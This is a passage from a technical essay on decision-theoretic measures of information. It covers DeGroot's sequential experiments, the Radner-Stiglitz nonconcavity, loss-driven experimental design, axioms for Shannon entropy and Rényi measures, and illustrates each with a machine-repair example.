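U_k(p) = min over X of E[U_{k−1}(p_X)]

where X ranges over the available experiments and p_X is the belief after the result. U_k(p) is the least expected final uncertainty for someone who has belief p and k experiments left. With n experiments left, the best choice is one that attains the minimum in U_n(p). After seeing its result, the experimenter uses U_{n−1} at the new belief to choose the next, and so on.

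Looking only one experiment ahead can give the wrong answer. At p = 0.05, a single use of the earlier test, which detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on 20% of sound machines, is worth nothing to the owner. But two positive results raise the fault probability to 0.52, and the owner then repairs the machine. Two positives occur with probability 0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.0785, and repairing in these cases reduces their contribution to the owner's expected loss from 0.405 to 0.157. Two tests are therefore worth 0.248.

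If each test costs 0.15, an owner who looks one step ahead will buy none. A better plan is to buy one test and buy a second only if the first is positive, which happens 23.5% of the time. The expected cost is 1.235 × 0.15 = 0.185, so the plan gains 0.063 on average. At each step of the recursion, one includes such costs by adding Wald's comparison between acting now and paying for another observation.

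Sometimes the solution to the recursion is to repeat one experiment X throughout. This is optimal if, at every belief and for each of the uncertainty functions U₀, U₁, …, U_{n−1}, X leaves no more expected uncertainty than any other available experiment. Being best for U₀ alone is not enough, because an early experiment also affects how useful later ones will be. An experiment above all the others in the Blackwell order always meets the condition because every U_k is concave.

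### When the two goals conflict

DeGroot found no general rule for reaching a set level of uncertainty as quickly as possible. He compared two experiments, one of which reveals either the state or nothing, to show that the better experiment for this goal can be the worse one for another.

Suppose the machine's owner can either call an inspector or use a sensor. On each visit, the inspector has a 40% chance of finding out whether the machine is faulty and otherwise learns nothing. The sensor's readings are right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is faulty. If p is the probability that the machine is faulty, we can measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), the Bayes risk of a forecaster scored by squared error.

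A visit from the inspector leaves the uncertainty at zero with probability 0.4 and unchanged otherwise, so its expected value is 0.6p(1 − p). For the sensor, let r be the probability of a positive reading. By Bayes' rule, the expected uncertainty after one reading is

0.16p(1 − p)/r + 0.16p(1 − p)/(1 − r) = 0.16p(1 − p)/(r(1 − r))

Since r(1 − r) is at most ¼, this is at least 0.64p(1 − p). The inspector is therefore better unless p is 0 or 1, when there is nothing to learn.

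The inspector also meets the condition for repetition. With one experiment left, the least expected uncertainty is U₁(p) = 0.6U(p). This is a constant multiple of U, so it ranks experiments as U does, and the same argument gives U₂(p) = 0.36U(p) and so on. However many experiments are allowed, the owner should call the inspector every time. Starting at p = 0.5, the expected uncertainty is as follows.

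| Number of experiments | Inspector only | Sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.085 |

Now suppose the owner wants to stop as soon as the uncertainty is 0.16 or less, which means a fault probability of at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. If the probability starts between 0.2 and 0.8, only a successful visit from the inspector can achieve this, so the owner needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 visits on average.

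The sensor is faster. At p = 0.5, one reading moves the fault probability to 0.2 or 0.8, and the owner can stop. Suppose instead that p is between 0.2 and 0.5. A negative reading reaches the target. A positive one, which has probability w = 0.2 + 0.6p, does not, and a second reading is needed. If that is also positive, the fault probability is above 0.8. If it is negative, the two readings cancel and the owner is back at p. A positive reading followed by a negative one has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in either state, so the expected number of readings N satisfies

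N = 1 + w + 0.16N

This gives N = (1.2 + 0.6p)/0.84, which lies between 1.57 and 1.79. Beliefs above 0.5 give the same range by symmetry. The sensor therefore reaches the target sooner than the inspector from every belief that has not already reached it. Combining the two does not help either, because calling the inspector once and then switching to the sensor takes 1 + 0.6N experiments on average, which is more than N whenever N is less than 2.5.

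The same reversal occurs if the inspector's chance of success is between 36% and 56%. Below 36%, the sensor leaves less expected uncertainty at some priors. Above 56%, the inspector is faster from some starting points.

The two goals conflict because reducing uncertainty below 0.16 counts toward only one of them. When the inspector succeeds, the uncertainty falls to zero, and the average includes the whole drop. An owner who only needs to reach 0.16 gains nothing from the drop below that level, and would prefer smaller but more dependable progress.

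A stricter target can favour the inspector. If the fault probability must be at most 0.01 or at least 0.99, an owner who starts at 0.5 needs about 6.6 sensor readings on average but still only 2.5 visits. An owner who starts at 0.02, however, should use the sensor first, because a single negative reading would be enough to reach the target, and call the inspector only if the reading is positive. So the best experiment can depend on how far the current belief is from the target, which is one reason a general rule is hard to find.

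### The value of a little information

At p = 0.05, one test is worth nothing to the owner, two are worth 0.25, three are worth 0.28 and four are worth 0.33. The second test adds more than the first, and the fourth more than the third, whereas economists usually expect each extra unit of a good to be worth less than the one before.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information often violates this expectation from the first unit. Let t measure the amount of information, with t = 0 meaning none. They assumed that there are finitely many states and results, that the probabilities of the results change smoothly with t near zero, and that some optimal rule's action after each result approaches the same fixed action as t approaches zero. Under these conditions, the marginal value of information at t = 0 is zero. Unless the information is useless in every amount, its marginal value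 must then rise over some range.

The reason is visible in the graph of the Bayes risk. The value of a result is the gap, at the new belief, between the graph and its tangent at the prior. If the graph is smoothly curved, a result that moves the belief by a small amount t has a value of order t², so a move of 0.01 has a value of order 0.0001.

For example, suppose a sensor is right with probability (1 + t)/2 in either state, so that it is no better than a coin toss when t = 0 and always right when t = 1. The table compares the sensor's value in three cases with that of an inspector who discovers the state with probability t.

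| Decision maker | Prior | Source | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with squared error | 0.5 | Sensor | t²/4 |
| Owner | 0.1 | Sensor | 0 until t exceeds 0.38 |
| Owner | 0.2 | Sensor | 1.6t |
| Forecaster with squared error | 0.5 | Inspector | t/4 |

The first two rows show Radner and Stiglitz's result. In the second, the sensor has to be right more than 69% of the time before a positive reading makes repairing the machine worthwhile. The other two rows are exceptions. At p = 0.2 the owner is indifferent between repairing and leaving the machine, so even a slight change of belief makes one action better. With the inspector, t affects how often the owner's belief changes, but not by how much, because every successful visit reveals the state.

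Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the theorem to infinitely many states and results. They separated its assumptions into conditions on the decision maker, which ensure that there is a single best action that changes gradually with beliefs, and conditions on the experiment, which ensure that information does not grow too quickly near t = 0. They give counterexamples for both kinds of condition. One works like the gauge described earlier, with a reading that is uniform between 0 and 1 in one state and between t and 1 + t in the other. However small t is, a reading outside the overlap reveals the state, so the first small amount of information has positive value.

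The result affects the demand for information. Suppose the forecaster in the first row pays ct for a sensor of quality t. The net gain, t²/4 − ct, is never greatest at an intermediate quality. The forecaster buys a perfect sensor if c is below 0.25 and no sensor if c is above it, so a small change in price can switch demand from a perfect sensor to none. Chade and Schlee mention that such jumps can prevent a competitive market from having an equilibrium.

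Chade and Schlee prove that no relabelling of quality removes this problem once costs are taken into account. For example, if the forecaster measured quality by t² instead of t, the value of information would rise in a straight line, but each sensor would have the same price and the choice would still be between a perfect sensor and none.

The number of observations often seems a natural measure of quantity, and in some models it avoids a zero marginal value at the start. For example, if each observation is normally distributed around the true state and sample size is treated as continuous, a very small sample typically changes belief by an amount proportional to the square root of its size. The gap in the graph is proportional to the square of this change, and therefore to the sample size.

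This does not guarantee diminishing returns. In one of Chade and Schlee's examples, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each observation is normal with variance 1 and a mean equal to the state, and an action a ≥ 0 has payoff 2a − sa² in state s. The expected payoff after n observations is 1.5 + 0.5eⁿ. The first observation adds 0.86, the second adds 2.34, and the increases grow without limit. Such growth requires unbounded payoffs. Chade and Schlee cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that with finitely many states and actions, the marginal value of observations eventually falls.

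*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the experiment alone that guarantees the first small amount of information has zero marginal value for every decision maker the paper considers. The condition is tight in the sense that when it fails, this marginal value is positive in some decision problem.

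### Choosing the best experiment of each size

These results are for a particular series of experiments, such as sensors of increasing accuracy. *A concavity in the value of information* (Whitmeyer, 2025) lets the decision maker choose among all experiments of a given size. The size of an experiment is the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior, for a strictly convex divergence such as the one derived from entropy. The value of the best experiment is then a concave function of size, and the marginal value at size zero is positive if the decision maker has at least two undominated actions.

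The proof uses a fair coin toss to choose between the best experiment of size 1 and the best experiment of size 3. The combined experiment has size 2, and its value is the average of the other two values. The best experiment of size 2 must be worth at least as much, as concavity requires.

The owner at p = 0.1 illustrates the difference from Radner and Stiglitz. A sensor that is right 69% of the time reduces expected entropy by about 0.028 but is worth nothing to the owner. An inspector with an 8.5% chance of discovering the state reduces expected entropy by the same amount and is worth 0.07, because learning the state for certain can change what the owner does.

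Whitmeyer also considers the worst experiment of each size. With finitely many states and undominated actions, its value is almost never concave. At nearly every prior, some small changes of belief leave the best action the same, and the worst experiment produces only those changes.

Whitmeyer's result is therefore consistent with Radner and Stiglitz's. It shows that the trouble comes from the restricted choice of experiments, which buyers often face. For example, a shop that sells only sensors of increasing accuracy cannot offer the owner a small chance of certainty.

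### Designing experiments for a particular loss

Researchers who design experiments by computer have usually tried to reduce entropy as much as possible. Some recent methods replace entropy with the Bayes risk of the decision that the data are needed for.

*Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies Bayes risk to Bayesian optimization, which looks for the highest values of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. At each step, the method evaluates the function at the point expected to reduce Bayes risk the most. Several established methods are special cases that differ only in the final action and its loss. In entropy search, the final action is to state a probability distribution for the location of the maximum, under logarithmic loss. In the knowledge gradient method, the final action is to name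 one point, and the loss is minus the function's value there. Expected improvement is similar but allows only points that have already been evaluated.

The general method can also handle tasks for which no specialized method existed. One test was to find five high points that were far apart on a function with several peaks. The general method divided its evaluations among five of the peaks, while the knowledge gradient concentrated on the highest. The general method also did better at finding five widely separated places in the United States with high vaccination rates. The tests compared it only with general-purpose methods, which were not designed for these tasks.

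In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) tested how much it matters to use the right loss in active learning, where a program chooses which examples to have labelled. The program started with three points on a curve and chose 25 more. One version minimized the expected squared error, while the other gave much more weight to errors where the curve was high. The average losses over 25 runs were as follows.

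| Method of choosing points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.92 | 343 |
| Minimize squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| Minimize weighted error | 1.59 | 72 |

Each version did best on the loss it was designed for. The version designed for weighted error did worse than random choice on ordinary squared error because it largely ignored the low parts of the curve. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on real data sets. Their method considers only one new label at a time, so it can miss examples that are useful only in combination, as the owner's two tests were.

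Planning a whole series of experiments requires more computation, because each possible set of results has its own best action. *Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) avoids finding each of these actions separately. It trains one neural network to choose the experiments and another to choose the final action, adjusting both to reduce the average loss in simulations. If the second network learns to choose a Bayes act after every set of results, the average loss equals the expected Bayes risk, which is what the first network should minimize.

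In one test, Action-BED had to recognize a handwritten digit from five small, noisy patches of the image, each 5 pixels square. It chose where to look and was right 97.4% of the time. Three methods based on entropy scored 95.1%, 91.6% and 81.8%, and choosing patches at random scored 71.4%. Only part of this advantage can come from the choice of uncertainty function. The 81.8% method was designed to reduce uncertainty about the whole image, although only the digit mattered. But the 95.1% method was designed to reduce entropy about the digit, which is the Bayes risk under the logarithmic loss used to train Action-BED. The gap between that method and Action-BED must therefore come from how well each was trained.

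A test with a simulated pendulum gives a clearer comparison of objectives. The program chose what forces to apply and then estimated three physical properties. Designs trained for squared error had an error of 0.0060, against 0.0072 for the best entropy-based method. When some properties counted more than others, designs trained for that weighted error had an error of 0.0035, against 0.0044. In both cases, the entropy-based method's final network was trained for the same loss, so the method was not at a disadvantage in making the estimates.

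Targeting the right loss does not always give the lowest error. In a task that involved locating two hidden signal sources, one entropy-based method had a squared error of 0.0021, compared with 0.0055 for Rossa and colleagues' method. The entropy-based method took about two and a half times as long to train and received feedback after every measurement, which may have helped it learn.

All these methods assume that whoever acts on the data will choose a Bayes act. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies the case where someone else acts by a fixed rule, as when a regulator applies a standard statistical test. For rules that depend only on the posterior, the paper proves that more informative data never raise the expected loss if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of the belief.

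Suppose a mechanic repairs the machine only if the fault probability p is at least 0.5, although the owner's threshold is 0.2. At p = 0.5 the mechanic repairs it, for a loss of 2. A sensor that is right 60% of the time would move p to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. The mechanic would still repair the machine at 0.6, but would leave it alone at 0.4, with an expected loss of 4. The sensor therefore raises the owner's expected loss from 2 to 3. A perfect test would lower it to 1, so the owner should choose either a much better sensor or none. Iqbal and Rainforth show that no Bayes risk can reproduce such preferences across all experiments, and they train designs directly on the loss that the fixed rule produces.

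## Shannon entropy and its rivals

Suppose a machine is in one of three states: sound, faulty motor or faulty pump. The table compares two beliefs about the machine, each written as the probabilities of these states in that order.

| Measure | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.56 |

An owner who has to name the state is more likely to be wrong with the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0) than with the other belief, so it is more uncertain as measured by zero-one loss. It is less uncertain as measured by entropy or the Brier score, because it rules out the pump.

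All three measures are symmetric, so swapping the states' probabilities doesn't change them. With two states, symmetric concave functions never rank two beliefs in opposite orders, because none of them falls as p moves towards 0.5. With three states, they still never do so when one belief is a mixture of rearrangements of the other. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is three parts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to one part (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The rearrangements are equally uncertain by symmetry, and their mixture is at least as uncertain by concavity. Neither belief in the table is such a mixture of the other, because mixtures of rearrangements of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) give every state at least 0.2, and mixtures of rearrangements of (0.5, 0.5, 0) give no state more than 0.5.

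Which of the two beliefs is more uncertain therefore depends on the function chosen to measure uncertainty. People with no particular decision in mind usually choose entropy.

### Premises that lead to entropy

Lindley chose entropy to measure uncertainty in experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Without losses to determine the measure, the choice has to rest on other premises.

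One is additivity. If two unrelated machines each have a fault probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit for each and 2 bits for the pair. The Brier score's function gives 0.5 for each machine but only 0.75 for the pair. Marschak (1974), in *Entropy, Economics, Physics*, wrote that additivity belongs to entropy alone, but Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, had already shown in 1961 that it does not. For any positive number α other than 1, the function

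H_α(p) = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ p(θ)^α

is also additive. It is now called the Rényi entropy of order α, and it approaches Shannon's entropy as α approaches 1.

To single out Shannon's entropy, one needs a stronger premise about questions answered in stages. Rényi takes it from a set of postulates by Fadeev:

H(tp₁, (1 − t)p₁, p₂, …) = H(p₁, p₂, …) + p₁H(t, 1 − t)

Suppose an owner with the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) first asks whether the machine is faulty and then, if it is, which part has failed. The entropy of the first question is 0.97 bits. The second arises with probability 0.4 and has an entropy of 1 bit, so the total is 0.97 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.37 bits, the entropy of the original belief. A symmetric, continuous measure that adds up in this way for every belief must be Shannon's entropy, apart from the choice of unit.

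This premise differs from DeGroot's result that the expected information from successive observations adds up, which holds for every concave function. Under the Brier score, learning whether the machine is faulty lowers the owner's expected uncertainty from 0.56 to 0.20, and learning which part has failed removes the remaining 0.20. These reductions add up as DeGroot's result requires. But the first answer reduces the owner's expected uncertainty by 0.36, while the same answer would give a reduction of 0.48 for someone who only wanted to know whether the machine was faulty. With entropy, the reduction is 0.97 bits for both. Fadeev's postulate therefore makes the information in an answer independent of what else the person wants to know.

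Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, argued for entropy from within decision theory. He observed that scientists seldom know clearly how useful their results will be, and proposed treating the reporting of a belief as the decision. The loss must be strictly proper, so that only an honest report is optimal. It must also be local, meaning it depends on the probability given to the true state but not on how the report divides the rest among the other states.

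With three or more states, these conditions and some smoothness leave only the logarithmic loss. Let f_θ(q(θ)) be the loss when θ is the true state. If an honest report is best, shifting a tiny amount of probability from state i to state j must leave the expected loss unchanged, to a first approximation. This requires

p(i)f_i′(p(i)) = p(j)f_j′(p(j))

If p(j) varies while p(i) stays fixed, with a third state making up the difference, the left side does not change, so the right side must be constant too. If the constant is −A, then f_j′(x) = −A/x and f_j(x) = −A log x + B_j. The numbers B_j add a linear function to the Bayes risk, which does not affect the information in any experiment. With only two states, the probability of one fixes that of the other, so locality rules out nothing.

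A later essay, also called *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, praises the theorem but concedes that locality is harder to justify than honesty. Locality is least convincing when some errors are nearer the truth than others. Suppose a repair takes 7 hours. Two forecasters each gave this a probability of 0.1, but one put the remaining 0.9 on 6 hours and the other put it on 60 hours. A local loss is the same for both forecasts. Under the continuous ranked probability score, which is proper but not local, the losses are 0.81 and about 43.

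In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) derived entropy from an axiom about DeGroot's information, the fall in expected loss that an observation brings. Their Data Processing Axiom requires that an observation never become more valuable when the states are relabelled, or some of them merged, without losing any information about the observation. The axiom involves neither reports nor locality.

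Suppose a light shows only whether the machine is faulty, and someone relabels every pump fault as a motor fault. The light is just as closely related to the new labels as to the old ones. The table gives the light's information for an owner who starts with probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

| Loss | Three states | Faults merged |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Brier | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic, in bits | 0.97 | 0.97 |

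Zero-one loss and the Brier score violate the axiom, because under both, merging the faults makes the light more valuable. Jiao and colleagues prove that with three or more states, the only information measure that satisfies the axiom is the expected fall in Shannon entropy, up to a constant factor. With two states, the axiom allows any symmetric concave function.

They present the axiom as a minimal requirement, because without it the benefit of an observation would have no unique value. They also suggest that the theorem partly explains why this measure is popular. Engineers use it, for example, to choose the questions in decision trees. Economists, physicists and information theorists have arrived at versions of it when measuring how much one series of events influences another.

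The axiom is stronger than it seems, because merging two states also changes the task. For an owner who has to order a spare part, the light is worth less when the motor and pump need different parts than when one part fits both. The axiom also rules out the owner's original losses, even though that problem has only two states. At p = 0.2, the test that detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on 20% of sound machines is worth 1.12. If the labels "faulty" and "sound" were swapped but the table of losses stayed the same, the test would be worth nothing. The axiom does not allow this difference, so it excludes every problem in which missing a fault is worse than an unnecessary repair.

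DeGroot mentions another advantage of logarithmic loss, which is that the information it assigns to a result, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does not depend on the scale used to measure the state. The divergence is the same whether an owner measures repair times in hours or in logarithms of hours, whereas the squared change in the mean depends on that choice.

### The decisions behind entropy

Each of these premises leaves something out of the measure: how finely the owner divides the states, how near a wrong forecast came, or which mistakes cause larger losses. Leaving these out is reasonable for someone who wants knowledge for its own sake. But Bernardo's argument illustrates DeGroot's point that the line between seeking knowledge and making a decision is not sharp. Bernardo's scientist is still a decision maker, whose action is to publish a distribution and whose loss is logarithmic.

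Some people do have that loss. Marschak, an economist, stressed that entropy gives the smallest average number of symbols needed to store or send a long series of messages. Suppose a factory reports the states of many machines in zeros and ones. With the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0), it needs one digit per machine. With (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), it could write 0 for a sound machine, 10 for a motor fault and 11 for a pump fault, which takes 1.4 digits on average. By coding long runs of machines together, it could bring the average as close as it liked to the entropy, 1.37.

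Another such person is a gambler who reinvests all winnings. Frankel and Kamenica credit J. L. Kelly with deriving entropy from a logarithmic utility in 1956. Suppose a bookmaker pays three times the stake on the true state and nothing on the others. The gambler maximizes long-run growth by dividing all wealth among the states in proportion to their probabilities. Wealth then doubles 0.585 times per bet, on average, with the belief (0.5, 0.5, 0), but only 0.214 times with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both figures equal log₂ 3 minus the entropy, so information that reduces the entropy raises the growth rate by the same amount.

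Marschak complained that people use entropy far outside such cases. It measures the cost of storing and sending information, but not the cost of collecting it or the gain to whoever uses it. That gain depends on the user's actions and payoffs, and it need not be a symmetric function of the belief. He pointed out that every symmetric concave function shares three of the properties that make entropy look like a natural measure of uncertainty: it is symmetric, it is greatest when all states are equally likely, and perfect information never increases it. He considered the remaining property, additivity, relevant only to the length of messages. He noted that the costs of transport and warehousing are also additive and have nothing to do with how useful the goods are.

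His mistake about additivity does not weaken this argument. If anything, the existence of other additive measures makes entropy look less special. Reid and Williamson similarly hold that Shannon developed his measure for problems of communication and that nothing makes it the only sensible one for learning and inference.

In some common models the choice of loss matters little. If the prior is normal and an instrument's reading is normally distributed around the true value with a known variance, DeGroot shows that the information in a reading under logarithmic loss is a constant plus a multiple of the information under squared error. The two losses therefore always agree on which of two readings was more informative. For example, if both variances are 1 and the reading moves the mean by d, the information is 0.10 + 0.5d² under logarithmic loss and d² under squared error. The losses disagree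 more often when there are a few distinct states and only some of them call for a different action.

### Two states: a mixture of repair decisions

By Schervish's theorem, introduced earlier, every cost of uncertainty with two states is a mixture of simple repair decisions, and one can compare measures by the weights they give to these decisions. The decision with threshold c, where a missed fault loses 1 − c and a needless repair loses c, contributes min((1 − c)p, c(1 − p)). If C is smooth, then

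C(p) = ∫₀¹ w(c) min((1 − c)p, c(1 − p)) dc, where w(c) = −C″(c)

Emir Shuford and colleagues published a result of this kind in 1966 for smooth scoring rules, and Schervish gave the general theorem in 1989.

To derive it, take someone with belief p who faces all these decisions at once. When c is below p, they repair the machine, at an expected loss of c(1 − p). When c is above p, they leave it alone, at an expected loss of (1 − c)p. The integral is therefore

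(1 − p) ∫₀ᵖ c w(c) dc + p ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) w(c) dc

Now put w = −C″ and integrate by parts. Since C(0) = C(1) = 0, the first integral is C(p) − pC′(p) and the second is C(p) + (1 − p)C′(p). Multiplying them by 1 − p and p and adding makes the terms in C′ cancel, which leaves C(p). (This works even if the slope of C is infinite at the ends. Because C is concave, cC′(c) lies between 0 and C(c) when c is small, so it vanishes as c approaches 0, and the same argument applies near 1.)

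If C has a corner, the threshold there has a lump of weight equal to the drop in slope. The owner's cost of uncertainty, min(8p, 2 − 2p), has its only corner at p = 0.2, where the slope falls from 8 to −2, so the threshold 0.2 has weight 10 and all other thresholds have weight zero. If the owner can also adjust the machine, with losses (2, 1), the cost becomes min(8p, 1 + p, 2 − 2p). The slope then falls by 7 at p = 1/7 and by 3 at p = 1/3. The owner's cost of uncertainty is then the same as that of someone who faces two separate repair decisions with those thresholds and weights.

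Equal weights give the Brier score's function. With w(c) = 4 at every threshold, the formula becomes

(1 − p) × 2p² + p × 2(1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

which is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². For weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), it becomes

(1 − p) ∫₀ᵖ dc/(1 − c) + p ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −(1 − p) log(1 − p) − p log p

which is Shannon's entropy.

The Bayes risk of the decision with threshold c is greatest at p = c, where it equals c(1 − c). Applying these weights divides each decision's risk by its maximum, so that every decision has a greatest risk of 1. With two states, the entropy of a belief is therefore the average of these rescaled risks over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The Brier score's function averages the risks without rescaling them, so decisions with thresholds near 0 or 1 contribute little.

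Frankel and Kamenica place both functions in a family whose weights are c^γ(1 − c)^γ. Setting γ = 0 gives a multiple of the Brier score's function, and γ = −1 gives entropy. When γ is above −1, the total weight is finite, so one can imagine a single decision being drawn at random. At −1 the total becomes infinite, which makes entropy the borderline case. The function √(p(1 − p)), which ranked every pair of experiments in the same way at all priors, is below that border, at γ = −1.5.

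Logarithmic loss penalizes false certainty severely because of its large weights near 0 and 1. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) quote the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that the rule treats giving zero probability to something extremely unlikely as "an unforgivable sin". Their comparison of one-day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017 contains an example. Lower numbers are better in every column.

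| Forecaster | Squared error | Logarithmic loss | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | Infinite | 0.273 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.275 |

The Korean forecasts are slightly better than Dublin's by squared error and by the share of errors, but a single forecast that gives zero probability to what happens makes the average logarithmic loss infinite. Whether this is a fault in the forecasts or in the loss depends on how people use the forecasts. An operator who would rely entirely on a forecast of "no chance of a flare" needs to know if such a forecast has been wrong, while one who only takes cheap precautions can largely ignore it.

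Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram, to avoid choosing a single set of weights. The height of the curve at a threshold of one half is the share of errors, and with their scaling the area under the curve is the average squared error. If one curve lies below another everywhere, that forecaster is better under every proper scoring rule and for every decision maker. The American forecasts beat the Korean ones in this way. When the curves cross, the diagram shows which users should prefer which forecaster, which an average over all thresholds does not show.

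### Why three states are harder

With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in each state. The Bayes risk of a decision between two actions has a crease along the straight line where the actions have equal expected loss, and this line runs all the way across the triangle. If every cost of uncertainty were a mixture of those from two-action decisions, it would again be enough to study two-action decisions.

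Naming which of three states is true is a counterexample. Its Bayes risk, 1 − max p(θ), is linear in each of the three regions where one answer is best. The creases between these regions run from the midpoint of each side of the triangle to the centre, where they end. Any straight line across the triangle therefore passes through the interior of at least one region. A two-action decision with its crease on that line would bend the mixture inside that region, and the other concave functions in the mixture could not cancel the bend, because they can only bend downwards. So no mixture that gives this Bayes risk can include a two-action decision.

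The three-action decision is not a mixture of other simpler decisions either. Any concave function in such a mixture would have to be linear in each of the three regions, with creases in the same places as the original. The three linear pieces fit together around the centre only if all three creases are scaled by the same factor, which makes the function a multiple of the original plus a linear function. The same is true of many decisions with four or more actions whose creases branch like a tree. A complete set of building blocks has to include all of these decisions, and they cannot be labelled by a single number, as they can by the threshold when there are two states.

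With three or more states, entropy and the Brier score's function still break down into two-action decisions, because each is a sum of terms that involve one state at a time. The term −p(θ) log p(θ) is a mixture of decisions about whether to act as if θ were true, with weight 1/c at threshold c. For the Brier score's term, p(θ)(1 − p(θ)), the weight is 2 at every threshold. Entropy therefore averages only over yes-or-no choices about single states and gives no weight to picking the right state from a list. This weakens the case for entropy as a neutral average for someone who does not yet know what they will have to decide.

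### Measures that are not concave

Rényi's entropies of order between 0 and 1 are concave for any number of states, so each is the Bayes risk of some decision problem. They are also additive and symmetric, so concavity, additivity and symmetry together do not single out Shannon's entropy.

At sufficiently high orders, Rényi entropy can rise on average after an informative test. As the order goes to infinity, it approaches −log max p(θ), called min-entropy, which cryptographers use to measure how hard a secret is to guess at the first attempt. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.1, and a test detects every fault but also gives a false alarm on four ninths of sound machines. An alarm has probability 0.5 and raises the fault probability to 0.2. Without an alarm, the machine is certainly sound. The test therefore raises the average min-entropy from about 0.152 to 0.161 bits.

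| Order | Before the test, in bits | Average after it, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shannon) | 0.469 | 0.361 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.236 |
| Infinite (min-entropy) | 0.152 | 0.161 |

By the last two measures, the test leaves the owner more uncertain on average. This can happen with two states at every order above 2, and with three states at order 2 as well. Suppose a test moves the belief (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to certainty or to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with equal probability. The entropy of order 2 is 0.295 bits before the test and averages 0.300 bits after it.

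By DeGroot's theorem, no decision problem has such a measure as its Bayes risk. One could accept that a test can increase uncertainty on average, but the owner would then have to count a free test as a loss even though they could ignore its result. There are two ways to repair the measure instead.

The simpler repair is to change the scale. Min-entropy puts beliefs in the same order as 1 − max p(θ), which is concave and is the Bayes risk for naming the state. Likewise, the entropy of order 2 puts beliefs in the same order as 1 − Σ p(θ)², the Brier score's function. Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, describe a family of measures, named after Sharma and Mittal, that contains both the original and the rescaled versions. It has two parameters. The order r is the power to which the formula raises the probabilities, and the degree t sets the scale:

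(1/(t − 1)) × [1 − (Σ p(θ)^r)^((t − 1)/(r − 1))]

Rényi's entropies are the limit of this family as the degree t approaches 1. For orders r above 1, the measure is concave whenever t is at least 2 − 1/r, so a degree of 2 is always enough. Raising the degree to make the measure concave also makes it non-additive, as in the earlier example where the Brier score for two machines was 0.75.

The other repair keeps the scale but changes how results are averaged. For min-entropy, this means averaging the probability that the best guess is right, then taking the logarithm. In the example, the best guess is right with probability 0.8 after an alarm and 1 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. This is the same as before the test, so the uncertainty stays at 0.152 bits. The repaired measure gives the test no value, which agrees with the bystander's losses, since the bystander would say "sound" whatever the result.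 With this repair, however, the uncertainty left by an experiment is no longer the plain average of the uncertainty after each result.

Both repairs give up part of the original measure to keep the rule that free information does no harm on average. They also show that the measure's scale was at fault. Its ranking of beliefs was acceptable, since some decision problem produces the same ranking, but averaging requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, and expected loss supplies one.

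### Which questions people ask

Psychologists have used these measures to judge how well people choose questions. In a task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on its back". Only the cards showing a vowel or an odd number can reveal a violation, but just 4% of participants in the original task chose exactly those two. Wason concluded that people are poor at looking for evidence against a hypothesis.

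That verdict depends on how one measures uncertainty. Meder and colleagues point out that someone trying to reduce Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of hypotheses still possible, would look only for violations. Evidence that makes a hypothesis very unlikely but does not exclude it leaves Hartley entropy unchanged. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that the most common choices are good if the aim is to reduce Shannon entropy and the features in the rule are rare.

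For many other tasks, the leading measures recommend the same question, so people's choices cannot show which one they follow. Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience Matters*, used a computer to search for tasks in which the measures disagree as much as possible. They compared four theories of what people try to maximize:

- information gain, the expected fall in Shannon's entropy
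- the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old
- probability gain, the expected improvement in the chance of naming the right state
- impact, the average distance that beliefs move

The expected Kullback-Leibler divergence equals the expected fall in Shannon entropy, so the two measures always rank questions alike. Probability gain is DeGroot's information for the bystander's task.

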